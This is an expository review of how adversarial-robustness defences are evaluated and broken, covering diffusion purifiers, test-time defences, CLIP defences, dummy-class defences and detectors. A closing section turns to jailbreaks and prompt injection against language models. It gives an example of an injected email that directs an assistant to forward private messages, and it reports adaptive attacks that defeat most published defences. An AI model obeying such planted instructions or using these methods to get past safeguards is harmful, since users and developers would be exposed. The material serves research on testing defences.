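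$$\big\|\,\varepsilon+c_t\,\delta-n(x_t,t)\,\big\|^2$$

The network therefore learns to predict, and so remove, a share cₜ of the attacker's change along with the noise. The extra training takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

Li and colleagues attacked the purifiers with their 200-step PGD and the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack. The table also includes two other threat models. One limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and the other limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

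| Defence | Clean accuracy | 8/255 per pixel | Limit on the sum | Limit on the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

ADBM's lead of 5.5 points over DiffPure is modest, and repeated measurements varied by about 2 points. At 8/255, both are more than 20 points behind adversarial training. The argument for purification comes from the last two columns, where a network trained for one kind of change does badly on the others. A defender who doesn't know what attackers will do might reasonably prefer ADBM.

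Li and colleagues also stress that real attackers rarely know the whole model. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, ADBM averaged 93.21% accuracy under three query attacks and one set of transferred examples, compared with 81.38% for the best adversarially trained network. But they made the transferred examples on the undefended classifier, which is a weak test. The 2026 comparison of purifiers described earlier found that examples made through one diffusion purifier fooled DiffPure 63.6% of the time, even at 4/255, so an attacker only has to guess that the target uses diffusion.

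#### The cost of an attack

Li and colleagues' attack takes 200 steps, averages 20 gradients at each and runs 100 cleaning steps for each gradient. That makes 400,000 passes through the denoiser per picture. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per picture for MEFA, 23 for the adjoint method and 4 for the surrogate, and one full experiment on DiffPure took nine days.

This is a serious burden for a tester with hundreds of images, which helps explain why weak evaluations lasted so long. It is little protection against an attacker who wants to get one image past a filter.

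The long chain of cleaning steps doesn't seem to add protection either. Li and colleagues tried DDIM, a faster sampler that adds no new noise during the backward steps. Under their attack, the defence scored 41.21% with 100 backward steps and 41.41% with one. A one-step purifier has no memory problem or long chain of gradients, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the second figure.

In the same experiments, the sampler that keeps adding noise scored 45.83% with exact gradients and 100 steps, less than 5 points above the deterministic DDIM sampler. In 2022, Nie and colleagues had measured a gap of about 31 points between their random and deterministic versions. Most of that gap probably arose because the attack they used was less effective against random defenses.

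#### TARO

The highest recent claims for diffusion purification come from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*. Their defence doesn't run the diffusion process from start to finish. It adds noise to the picture at two or three different levels, denoises each version, and moves the picture towards a combination of the results. The version with more noise gives a coarse estimate u_c, which keeps the overall structure but loses detail. The version with less noise gives a finer estimate u_f, which may also keep some of the attack. With two levels, the target is

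$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

If a pixel is 100 in the coarse estimate and 110 in the fine one, and γ is 1.5, the target is 115. The defence repeats this several times before passing the picture to the classifier.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best version scored 93.04% under BPDA with EOT. The main test used 20 steps of PGD with EOT and approximated the gradient through the repeated updates by a single step. The best score there was 88.57%. Wesego and Rooshenas then ran AutoAttack through the complete process on 128 pictures, and the two-level version fell from 88.27% to 71.09%. TARO-2-AA, a version that adds a second network trained to recognise adversarial changes, didn't fall, scoring 87.50%. It also scored 90.10% under the low-frequency attack on 64 pictures, while a version of DiffPure scored 0.0%.

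In the same paper, Wesego and Rooshenas re-examined CLIPure, another purifier that updates the picture by optimisation. Its designers had reported 91.1% accuracy under attack, but their attack treated each update as a constant. When Wesego and Rooshenas used the full gradient, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

TARO-2-AA's score is only 3.5 points below its clean accuracy of 91.01%, which would be remarkable for any defence at this bound. AutoAttack is a poor basis for such a claim, since it left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy while PGD, using the same kind of gradient, left it with 46.84%. TARO-2-AA still needs to be tested against PGD with exact gradients through every update and a few hundred steps, increasing the steps and averaging until the score stops falling.

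## Defences that adapt at test time

TARO and CLIPure adjust each picture in a loop before classifying it. Many defences without a diffusion model do something similar, and researchers call them *adaptive test-time defences*. "Adaptive" refers to the defence, which changes its computation for each input, and not to the attacks used to test it, which are often non-adaptive.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these defences. Some change the image (input purification), and others change the network's parameters or internal values (model adaptation). Most run an optimisation loop for every image, often guided by a second, learned network.

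### Why a fixed attack struggles

A purifying defence typically looks for a small correction c(x) that lowers some score A, such as a detector's estimate of how likely it is that someone has tampered with the picture. The classifier f then labels x + c(x). By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(x+c(x)),y\big)=\big(I+J_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=x+c(x)}$$

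where I is the identity matrix and J_c describes how the correction changes when the picture changes. An attack on the bare classifier ignores the correction altogether. BPDA with the identity function runs the correction but leaves J_c out of the gradient.

Suppose the correction removes 60% of any change to a pixel. Then J_c is −0.6 for that pixel, and the true slope is 0.4 times the one BPDA uses. The two slopes have the same sign, so the attack still works. If the correction removes 150% of the change, the factor is −0.5, so BPDA moves the pixel the wrong way at every step.

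Computing J_c exactly requires differentiating through the whole loop. Some loops contain operations without a usable derivative, and others have so many steps that the gradient vanishes. Several of these defences also make random choices. RobustBench excludes defences that optimise at test time because no standard attack handles all of these problems reliably.

### Nine defences re-tested

The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which Croce and colleagues tested at 2/255. The last column compares each defence's running time with that of the network without the defence.

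| Defence | What it does for each picture | Earlier accuracy | New attack | Bare network | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | lets internal features settle under a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge Defense | raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
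| AID-purifier | lowers a detector's suspicion | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Natural supervision | makes different views of the picture agree | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | adds noise and removes it with a learned network | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| ATLD+ | takes one step towards what a discriminator calls clean | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Closed-loop control | corrects the output of each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
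| SOAP | makes predictions on two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

The attacks used known techniques, but the best combination was different for nearly every defence. The designers of closed-loop control had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the loop's gradients were too hard to compute. Their paper reported 50% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% when they repeated the test. They then let the loop finish, treated its corrections as constants and differentiated only the final pass through the network. With this shortcut, the same 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%. The shortcut had failed against CLIPure, so a tester can't assume it will work.

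In SOAP's original evaluation, a one-step attack often beat PGD, which is one of the 2018 warning signs. Croce and colleagues attacked SOAP by averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images in its loop, which pushed the whole path towards a wrong label. For Hedge Defense, they made adversarial examples against a version with 5 loop steps instead of 20. ADP's designers had tested it with BPDA, although every step of the defence was differentiable. An attack that used direct gradients, averaged over 200 random runs at each attack step, cut ADP's accuracy by more than half.

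#### Clean pictures passed off as attacks

Several of the original papers had tested the defended network on adversarial examples that AutoAttack generated against the base network. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or the image is already misclassified. SODEF's base network has 53.9% robust accuracy, so at least 539 of every 1,000 "adversarial" images were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves its successful examples close to the decision boundary, where a small correction can undo them.

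Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on every picture, kept the altered version with the highest loss even if it hadn't fooled the undefended network, and tested the defence on that version. SODEF scored 60.9% on the AutoAttack pictures and 52.2% on these. Testing on the AutoAttack pictures always errs towards overstating robustness, so it can make a useless defence look helpful.

### The bare network as a control

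The most useful column in the table is the one for the bare network. The network scores 58.4% with the defence, but without it the network scores 59.4% and runs about 400 times faster.

Five of the nine defences were built on adversarially trained networks. Four of these scored lower than the network alone, and the fifth did no better. Most of the drops are one or two points, which could be due to chance with about 1,000 test pictures, but AID-purifier's 5.5-point drop is harder to explain that way. The comparison also tends to favour the defence, because standard attacks give a close estimate of an adversarially trained network's true robustness, whereas a better attack might still lower the defended score.

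Anti-adversaries changes an image to make the network more confident in the label it already predicts, so apart from rounding errors the label never changes. The defended and undefended networks are therefore right on the same images. The defence only flattens the loss, which stops attacks that rely on confidence scores. Croce and colleagues used RayS, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% accuracy for both networks. Adversarial examples generated with APGD on the undefended network reduced both to 63.7%.

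The other four defences added some robustness to networks that had little or none. ADP added the most, but its 33.7% is about ten points below the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which needs no extra computation at test time. AID-purifier also helped on house numbers, where it raised the network's score from 10.5% to 29.1%, or 25.0% under a longer attack, but ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40%.

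Croce and colleagues still think adapting at test time could work, and suggest that the extra computation might one day burden attackers more than defenders. For now, it mainly makes the defences harder to test. To fit the natural supervision defence on one graphics card, Croce and colleagues had to process 50 images at a time instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence slightly.

#### SODEF and DISCO

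SODEF passes an image's features through a *neural ODE*, a layer that changes them gradually according to a learned differential equation. Training gives the equation stable resting points, so slightly disturbed features should drift back to the same place. An attack can still succeed if it pushes the features far enough that they settle at a different resting point.

The original evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, which also failed on DiffPure. Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through the solver's steps instead. All three figures are for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

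| Network | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bare network | ordinary | 53.69% |
| With SODEF | adjoint | 57.76% |
| With SODEF | full | 49.28% |

SODEF seems to add 4 points when tested with adjoint gradients, but it loses more than 4 with full gradients. From the last two rows alone, a tester would conclude that the first evaluation was too generous, but not that the network is better off without SODEF. The neural ODE entry that RobustBench flags as potentially unreliable is a larger version of SODEF.

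A defence can appear robust under a weak attack even without a loop. DISCO, for example, is a learned correction network that predicts a clean value for each pixel from its surroundings. Lee and Kim report that its robust accuracy is 47.18% under BPDA, which skips the correction network when computing gradients, and 0.00% when the gradients pass through the network.

### Test-time defences for CLIP

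Much of the recent work concerns CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can do this for classes it was never specifically trained on. Adversarial training tends to damage that ability, which makes a defence that leaves the model unchanged attractive.

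Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC) in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. They noticed that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked picture unusually little. When TTC detects this, it runs a few steps of PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, with the aim of escaping the attacker's wrong label. At an attack budget of 4/255, TTC averaged 20.63% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 0.09% for undefended CLIP.

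The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's parameters but did not know that TTC was in use. Xing and colleagues cite the 2022 study when discussing limitations and formulate an attack that accounts for TTC, but report no results for it.

ATAC, which Su and Balogh (2025) introduced in *ATAC*, corrects the embedding instead of the picture. It makes five altered copies, one flipped and four rotated, and computes the differences d₁, …, d₅ between the original embedding and theirs. It then measures how well these agree with their average d̄:

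$$\tau=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i,\bar d)$$

The differences tend to point the same way for attacked pictures and to scatter for clean ones. If τ is above 0.85, ATAC shifts the embedding by seven times the average difference; otherwise it leaves it unchanged.

#### Robust accuracy above clean accuracy

Under 10-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC's accuracy averaged 80.94% over 13 datasets, while its clean accuracy was 60.20%. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The PGD result therefore overestimates ATAC's robust accuracy by at least 20 points. On six of the datasets, raising the perturbation bound to 127.5/255, half the full range of pixel values, increased accuracy from about 81% to 88.74%.

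As Su and Balogh explain, PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the true class, and ATAC can detect and reverse that push. They tested this explanation by aiming PGD at a chosen wrong label instead, still on undefended CLIP. ATAC's accuracy on the six datasets fell to 35.44%, although the attack used no information about ATAC.

In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect, which they call *label leakage*, in two related defences, AOM and DefendCLIP. When PGD attacks a picture that CLIP already gets wrong, it still pushes the picture away from the true label, so reversing the push can make CLIP's answer right. The defences' correction almost never did this when the same pictures had not been attacked. With the most favourable settings, leakage helped raise measured robustness to 85.3% for a model with 66.5% clean accuracy. It added only 4.5 points at 4/255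 with DefendCLIP's published settings.

They didn't test ATAC, but its AutoAttack results fit the explanation. AutoAttack doesn't alter pictures that are already misclassified, so those pictures can't leak. ATAC scored 60.23% under AutoAttack on the same six datasets, nearly the same as undefended CLIP's clean accuracy (60.76%).

#### Attacks written for TTC and ATAC

Su and Balogh then tested each defence against two attacks designed for it. Xing and colleagues had proposed one of the attacks on TTC, and Su and Balogh wrote the other three. ATAC's correction switches on abruptly at τ = 0.85, which gives no useful gradient, so Su and Balogh replaced the switch with a steep but smooth curve. Their "Lure" attack maximises the classification loss plus τ, and is designed to trigger the correction and still produce a wrong label. Their "Avoid" attack is designed to fool undefended CLIP while keeping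 τ low enough that the correction stays off. The attacks on TTC follow the same strategies.

| Attack at 4/255, average of six datasets | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on undefended CLIP | 16.46% | 76.67% |
| Avoid | 2.78% | 24.25% |
| Lure | 1.28% | 7.21% |

ATAC's accuracy is 69 points lower under the better adaptive attack than under ordinary PGD. TTC's accuracy under attack is already close to zero, so a stronger attack would hardly change the conclusion about it.

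The attacks on ATAC were probably too weak to settle how robust it is. Each took 10 steps from one random start, with a single fixed weight on the τ term in its loss. Tramèr and colleagues had found that such combined losses usually need careful tuning. This loss keeps rewarding changes to τ after τ has crossed the threshold, when they no longer help. Both attacks also push the prediction away from the true label, although Su and Balogh had just shown that aiming at a wrong label works much better against ATAC.

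The Avoid result is especially suspicious because the attack failed on a quarter of the pictures, even though keeping the correction off leaves only undefended CLIP, which has almost no robustness at this bound. Su and Balogh argue that raising the loss conflicts with keeping τ low. They may be right, but a ten-step attack with one weight is little evidence for it.

They also count the time needed to attack ATAC as an advantage, since an attack takes 0.65 seconds per picture, compared with about 0.15 for TTC. At that rate, 500 steps would take about half a minute per picture. That would not deter an attacker, so testers have little excuse for stopping at 10 steps.

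ATAC's 7.21% is an upper bound from a short attack, and a targeted version of Lure with more steps and restarts could well bring it close to zero. If the figure did hold up, it would be a fair result, because the two best adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP in the same study average about 7% on these six datasets under ordinary PGD and lose far more clean accuracy.

#### Testing practice in 2026

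Most CLIP defences get even less scrutiny. *FPT-Noise* (2025) and *Beyond False Stability* (2026) both assume that the attacker is unaware of the defence. Malik and colleagues make the same assumption for their defence, ReACT-CLIP, and list five earlier defences that rely on it. They argue that an attacker can download CLIP without knowing what a particular user has added to it. This threat model is legitimate but narrow, and the protection may disappear once an attacker guesses which published defence is running.

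ReACT-CLIP uses a picture's response to random noise to estimate how strongly to correct its embedding. Malik and colleagues avoid label leakage by attacking only pictures that CLIP classifies correctly, and report 58.47% accuracy at 1/255 and 59.83% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the bound, so this increase is another of the 2018 warning signs. The attack did no better with a bound 16 times as large, probably because larger changes also made the pictures easier to detect and correct. An attacker who knew about ReACT-CLIP would have no reason to make these larger changes.

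## Dummy-class defences and detectors

An attack with accurate gradients can still overestimate robustness if it aims for a result that doesn't harm the defended system. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DUCAT, a defence that scored 58.61% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a bound of 8/255. An attack aimed at DUCAT's actual decision rule later reduced this to 29.52%.

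### How DUCAT works

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an attacked picture the same label as the original. Wang and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different version of adversarial training, and found that most adversarial examples fooled either all four or none. They concluded that some attacked pictures are too hard to put in the original class, and that training a network to do so lowers its accuracy on clean pictures.

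DUCAT gives these pictures somewhere else to go. It doubles the network's last layer, so that a classifier with C classes has C extra outputs, one *dummy class* for each real class. During training, the label for a clean picture of a ship is 75% "ship" and 25% "dummy ship", while the label for an attacked version is 100% "dummy ship". At test time, the defence finds the highest of the 2C outputs, numbered g, and converts dummy classes back:

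$$\hat y=\begin{cases}g & \text{if } g\le C\\ g-C & \text{if } g>C\end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues used the new labels only for the last 25 of 130 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. Compared with the same network under plain adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 58.61%. The gain under AutoAttack should have raised suspicion, because a larger last layer and 25 passes with new labels had added about 12 points, while Wang and colleagues estimated that the best robust accuracy in the field had improved by about one point a year since 2018.

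### An attack that stops too soon

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken when the highest output isn't the true class. On a network with dummy classes, "dummy ship" meets that condition for a picture of a ship. The following made-up logits show the problem:

| | Ship | Frog | Dummy ship | Dummy frog | Highest output | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | ship | ship |
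| After a standard attack | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | dummy ship | ship |
| After an attack on both ship outputs | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | frog | frog |

In the second row, "ship" is no longer the highest output, so AutoAttack records a success and stops attacking the image. The defence then converts "dummy ship" to "ship" and gets the answer right. Training has made the dummy class the easiest one to push the image into, so an attack that follows an accurate gradient ends up there.

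Better gradients therefore don't solve the problem. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 100 steps of an attack whose loss reduces rounding errors in the gradient. DUCAT kept 65.14% accuracy under this attack, compared with 62.71% under plain PGD. DUCAT also follows all three of RobustBench's rules, because it has usable gradients, makes no random choices and runs no optimisation loop.

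### The Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack

Yu and colleagues start from what counts as a real failure. For a picture of class y, some output other than y and its dummy must be higher than both of them:

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+C})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+C\}}z_i$$

An attack succeeds if it makes the model predict the dummy of a wrong class, because the defence converts that prediction to the wrong class. In the table, the standard attack lowers the lead of the two ship outputs only from 6 to 4, while the attack in the last row turns it into a deficit of 2.

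To reach this goal, the attack raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the true class and one for its dummy:

$$L=\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y+C),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+C})}}$$

Here z̃ is the list of logits divided by the gap between the two highest, which guards against the vanishing gradients that occur with ordinary cross-entropy. The weight α makes the attack focus more on whichever ship output is higher. With c = 2, close to the best value for one of the networks, logits of 4 for "ship" and 7 for "dummy ship" put 99.8% of the weight on the dummy. Logits of 5 for "ship" and 4.5 for "dummy ship" split the weight 73% to 27%. A very large c puts nearly all the weight on the higher output. Yu and colleagues found that this made the attack weaker, probably because pushing down one output at a time lets the other rise.

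The basic version of Yu and colleagues' attack takes 100 steps, and a longer version takes 1,000 and also targets particular wrong classes. They count AutoAttack's budget as 4,900 steps, but their basic attack surpassed its result after three steps. They tested DUCAT on top of three kinds of adversarial training. The last column of the table below adds Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack scores for the same training without dummy classes. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

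| Training method | DUCAT, AutoAttack | DUCAT, 100 steps | DUCAT, 1,000 steps | No dummy classes, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% | 46.74% |
| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% | 46.70% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% | 47.72% |

The dummy classes made all three networks less robust, by 17, 7 and 16 points. On CIFAR-100, adding DUCAT to plain adversarial training lowered robust accuracy from 25.02% to 10.55%. DUCAT does improve clean accuracy, but it reduces robustness, which is the trade-off Wang and colleagues set out to avoid.

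### The test DUCAT's designers ran

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get round the dummy classes. They ran ten steps of PGD towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which is a sensible goal because reaching a wrong real class always fools the defence. Accuracy was 70.23% under this attack and 65.10% under ordinary PGD, so they concluded that aiming at particular classes posed no extra threat.

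Their own control shows that this test was weak. On the network without dummy classes, accuracy was 73.02% under the random-target attack and 51.81% under ordinary PGD. Since the random-target attack left accuracy 21 points higher than PGD did on a familiar network, it can't show much about a new one. Targeting every wrong class, as AutoAttack's targeted attacks do on CIFAR-10, would have been a much better test.

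Wang and colleagues also defined the threat model so that a white-box attacker knows the network but not the mapping from dummy to real classes. They argue that a defender could shuffle the dummy classes to hide which real class each one belongs to. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, but an attacker shouldn't need to guess. For a clean image of a ship, for example, training puts a quarter of the label on the ship's dummy class, so a few clean images from each class would probably reveal the pairs. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could work out the pairs with repeated queries.

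### Detectors and the 2017 study

A dummy class works like an alarm that also corrects the label. A detector raises the alarm and rejects the picture. The attacker then has to satisfy two conditions with the same altered picture: the classifier must give a wrong label, and the detector must accept it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, writes ⊥ for a rejection and counts a defence f as robust on a picture x with label y only if

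$$f(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every allowed } x'$$

The first condition stops a defence from scoring well by rejecting everything.

Early detectors were rarely tested against an attacker who tried to meet both conditions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Six did much worse than their designers believed even against an attacker who didn't know about them, simply because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack.

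One of the ten detectors was a forerunner of DUCAT. Grosse and colleagues added a single extra class for adversarial examples and retrained the network with it. On handwritten digits, the retrained network detected 98.5% of attacks made on the original network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained network directly, aiming each picture at a particular wrong digit. Every attack succeeded, with changes about 10% larger on average than the original network required. An attack aimed at a real class automatically avoids the extra class, so they did not encounter the problem that later affected AutoAttack.

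For a detector that is a separate network, they built the extra class themselves. Let D be the detector's score, positive when it finds the picture suspicious, and let z₁, …, z_N be the classifier's logits. The combined model keeps those logits and adds one more:

$$G_{N+1}(x)=\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j z_j(x)$$

If the highest logit is 6 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 9, which is above 6, so the picture is rejected. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores only 3, so the picture is not rejected. The attacker can treat the classifier and detector as one network and run an ordinary targeted attack on it. This attack also succeeded every time against a detector by Gong and colleagues.

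The same method failed on a detector that switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, because its score changed on a very different scale from the logits and the attack couldn't balance the two. Carlini and Wagner abandoned the combined model and looked for pictures that many random versions of the network would all give the chosen wrong label, since the detector doesn't flag a picture when the predictions agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, though still invisible, and they considered this detector the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken.

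Another detector looked for unusual patterns in images of handwritten digits. It worked because the border pixels in that dataset are almost always exactly zero, and attacks usually change them slightly. This difference between clean and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10.

### Meeting two goals at once

Many later attacks on detectors added together the two goals of fooling the classifier and fooling the detector with a fixed weight, as *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* had done. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. The attack may use up its limited changes fooling the detector by a huge margin while the classifier still gives the right label, a problem they call *perturbation waste*.

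Their attack works on one goal at a time. It works on the classifier until the picture gets the attacker's chosen label, then on the detector. To avoid undoing earlier progress, it removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier is (3, −2) and the best direction for fooling the detector is (0, 1). The attack moves along (3, 0), which helps fool the classifier without affecting the detector.

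Bryniarski and colleagues broke four published detectors, one of which, the Honeypot defence, closely resembles DUCAT. Honeypot deliberately trains weaknesses into the network so that attacks find them first and leave a recognisable trace. This only works against attacks that have no reason to avoid those weaknesses. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on CIFAR-10. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded every time at the same perturbation bound.

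### Checking a detector's claim without attacking it

Detectors have no equivalent of RobustBench, so readers have little to compare a new result with. Tramèr shows that a detector robust at some bound can be turned into a classifier robust at half that bound, so readers can compare a detector's result with those for ordinary classifiers.

A detector that is robust at 8/255 can be turned into a classifier that is robust at 4/255. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture by at most 4/255. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the classifier returns its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within 4/255 of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. Such a picture always exists, because the original is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most 8/255 from the original, and within that distance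 the detector never accepts a picture that is labelled wrongly.

The search would take far too long in practice, but an extraordinarily robust classifier built this way would still be a surprise, because nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computation of this kind. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed at least 80% robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of 26/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored 44% at half that bound. Claims for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier much more robust than any then known, mostly because their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

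A detector's claim can pass this check and still be wrong. The Odds Are Odd was one of the two detectors that passed, with a claimed accuracy of at least 66% at 8/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255, but Tramèr and others had already broken it completely.

### Fitting a defence to a benchmark by accident

Dummy-class defences may exploit the weaknesses of standard tests unintentionally, although Yu and colleagues describe them as doing so strategically. Wang and colleagues published their code, explained the conversion step and themselves raised the question of bypassing it.

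A simpler explanation is that their design choices, though each was reasonable, together favoured a defence that AutoAttack overrates. An early version used strict labels, which put clean pictures entirely in the real classes and attacked ones entirely in the dummy classes. It did very well under ten steps of PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack, so they softened the labels. They also compared starting times and label weights by accuracy under the same two attacks.

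Selection can have the same effect across a whole field. Suppose 100 new defences are equally robust, and AutoAttack's error in measuring their robustness has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring defence will typically score about 5 points above the average, and it is the one most likely to be published as an advance.

A benchmark can reduce the problem by testing the final decision. Croce and colleagues define a classifier as having one score per class, and DUCAT fits that definition if the tested model includes the conversion step:

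$$s_k=\max(z_k,\,z_{k+C})$$

With these scores, AutoAttack's usual success condition is the same as the one Yu and colleagues derived. Neither paper reports this test. It might be less effective than their attack, since taking the maximum is the kind of abrupt switch that weakened it, but it would stop AutoAttack from recording a success when it reaches "dummy ship". A benchmark can also compare the number of successes the attack records with the number of wrong final answers. A large difference means that the attack and the defence use different definitions of failure.

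Adding the new attack to the standard ensemble would help less, because it can only be run if the pairing of outputs is known, and other defences have no such pairs. Croce and colleagues hoped that adaptive attacks from outsiders would prevent "overadaptation of new defenses to AutoAttack". But RobustBench's automatic warning would probably not have prompted anyone to try an adaptive attack on DUCAT, because Square Attack also stops at the dummy class.

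## Twelve defences for language models

No standard attack on language models is as reliable as AutoAttack, so researchers often test defences with a stored list of prompts that fooled earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods that learn from each failed attempt. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The figures from here on are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defence.

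### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model receives text, called a *prompt*, and writes a reply. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with making a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe Google's tests of its own models. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise unread email. One of the emails instructs it to forward private messages to the attacker, and the assistant may obey. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's instructions and the untrusted email as one stream of text and doesn't reliably tell them apart. The danger is greatest with *agents*, models that can use tools such as email, calendars and a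 computer's command line.

### Why text has no PGD

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models make every part of measuring adversarial robustness harder.

The search is harder because text is discrete. PGD can raise a pixel value from 100 to 102 and recompute the gradient. A prompt consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A gradient can give a direction in the model's internal space, but the attack then has to jump to a real token, where that direction may no longer be right. The best-known gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore tries many token swaps. In its usual setting, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, 256,000 in total, to find 20 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of that length.

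Attacks on language models also have no natural perturbation bound, because a real attacker can write anything. That makes it unclear what should count as an attack. For example, someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets harmful text but hasn't found a weakness.

The third difficulty is scoring, because a harmful reply is harder to recognise than a wrong label. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence could run the same judge on its own replies and block any that the judge flags as harmful. It would then get a perfect score even if some of the replies it let through were harmful.

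Prompt injections are easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. But a yes-or-no result can't guide a search, because all failed attempts score the same. In one of their attacks, Shi and colleagues got around this by counting the edits needed to turn the model's output into the attacker's intended command, so a near miss scored better than an unrelated reply.

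### What a stored set of prompts measures

HarmBench, a common test for jailbreaks, is a list of harmful requests. AgentDojo, a common test for prompt injection, simulates an agent's work in an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank, and comes with a few fixed attack templates. Tests like these show whether a model resists published attacks. They are useful for checking that a new version hasn't become worse, but a defence can do well on them just because its designers trained it on similar attacks.

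Google's tests show that reusing attacks made for an older model can greatly overstate a new model's robustness. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, and these succeeded against that model 92% of the time. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks, the same prompts succeeded only 18% of the time. But when Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 directly, their best attack succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations involving a calendar and 53.6% of those involving email. The two tests used different tools, so the gap isn't exact, but the 18% figure was clearly far too low.

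*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how well attacks transfer between models. They saved 62 successful attack sequences against three leading models and replayed each sequence three times against each model. The sequences worked again 67.2% of the time on the original model, but only 11.8% of the time on the other two. A model can therefore resist most attacks from a stored set and still be vulnerable to attacks developed against it.

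### Four ways to search for an attack

Nasr and colleagues consider three levels of access. The attacker may know the whole model, including its parameters, see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or see only the final text. At every level, they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power.

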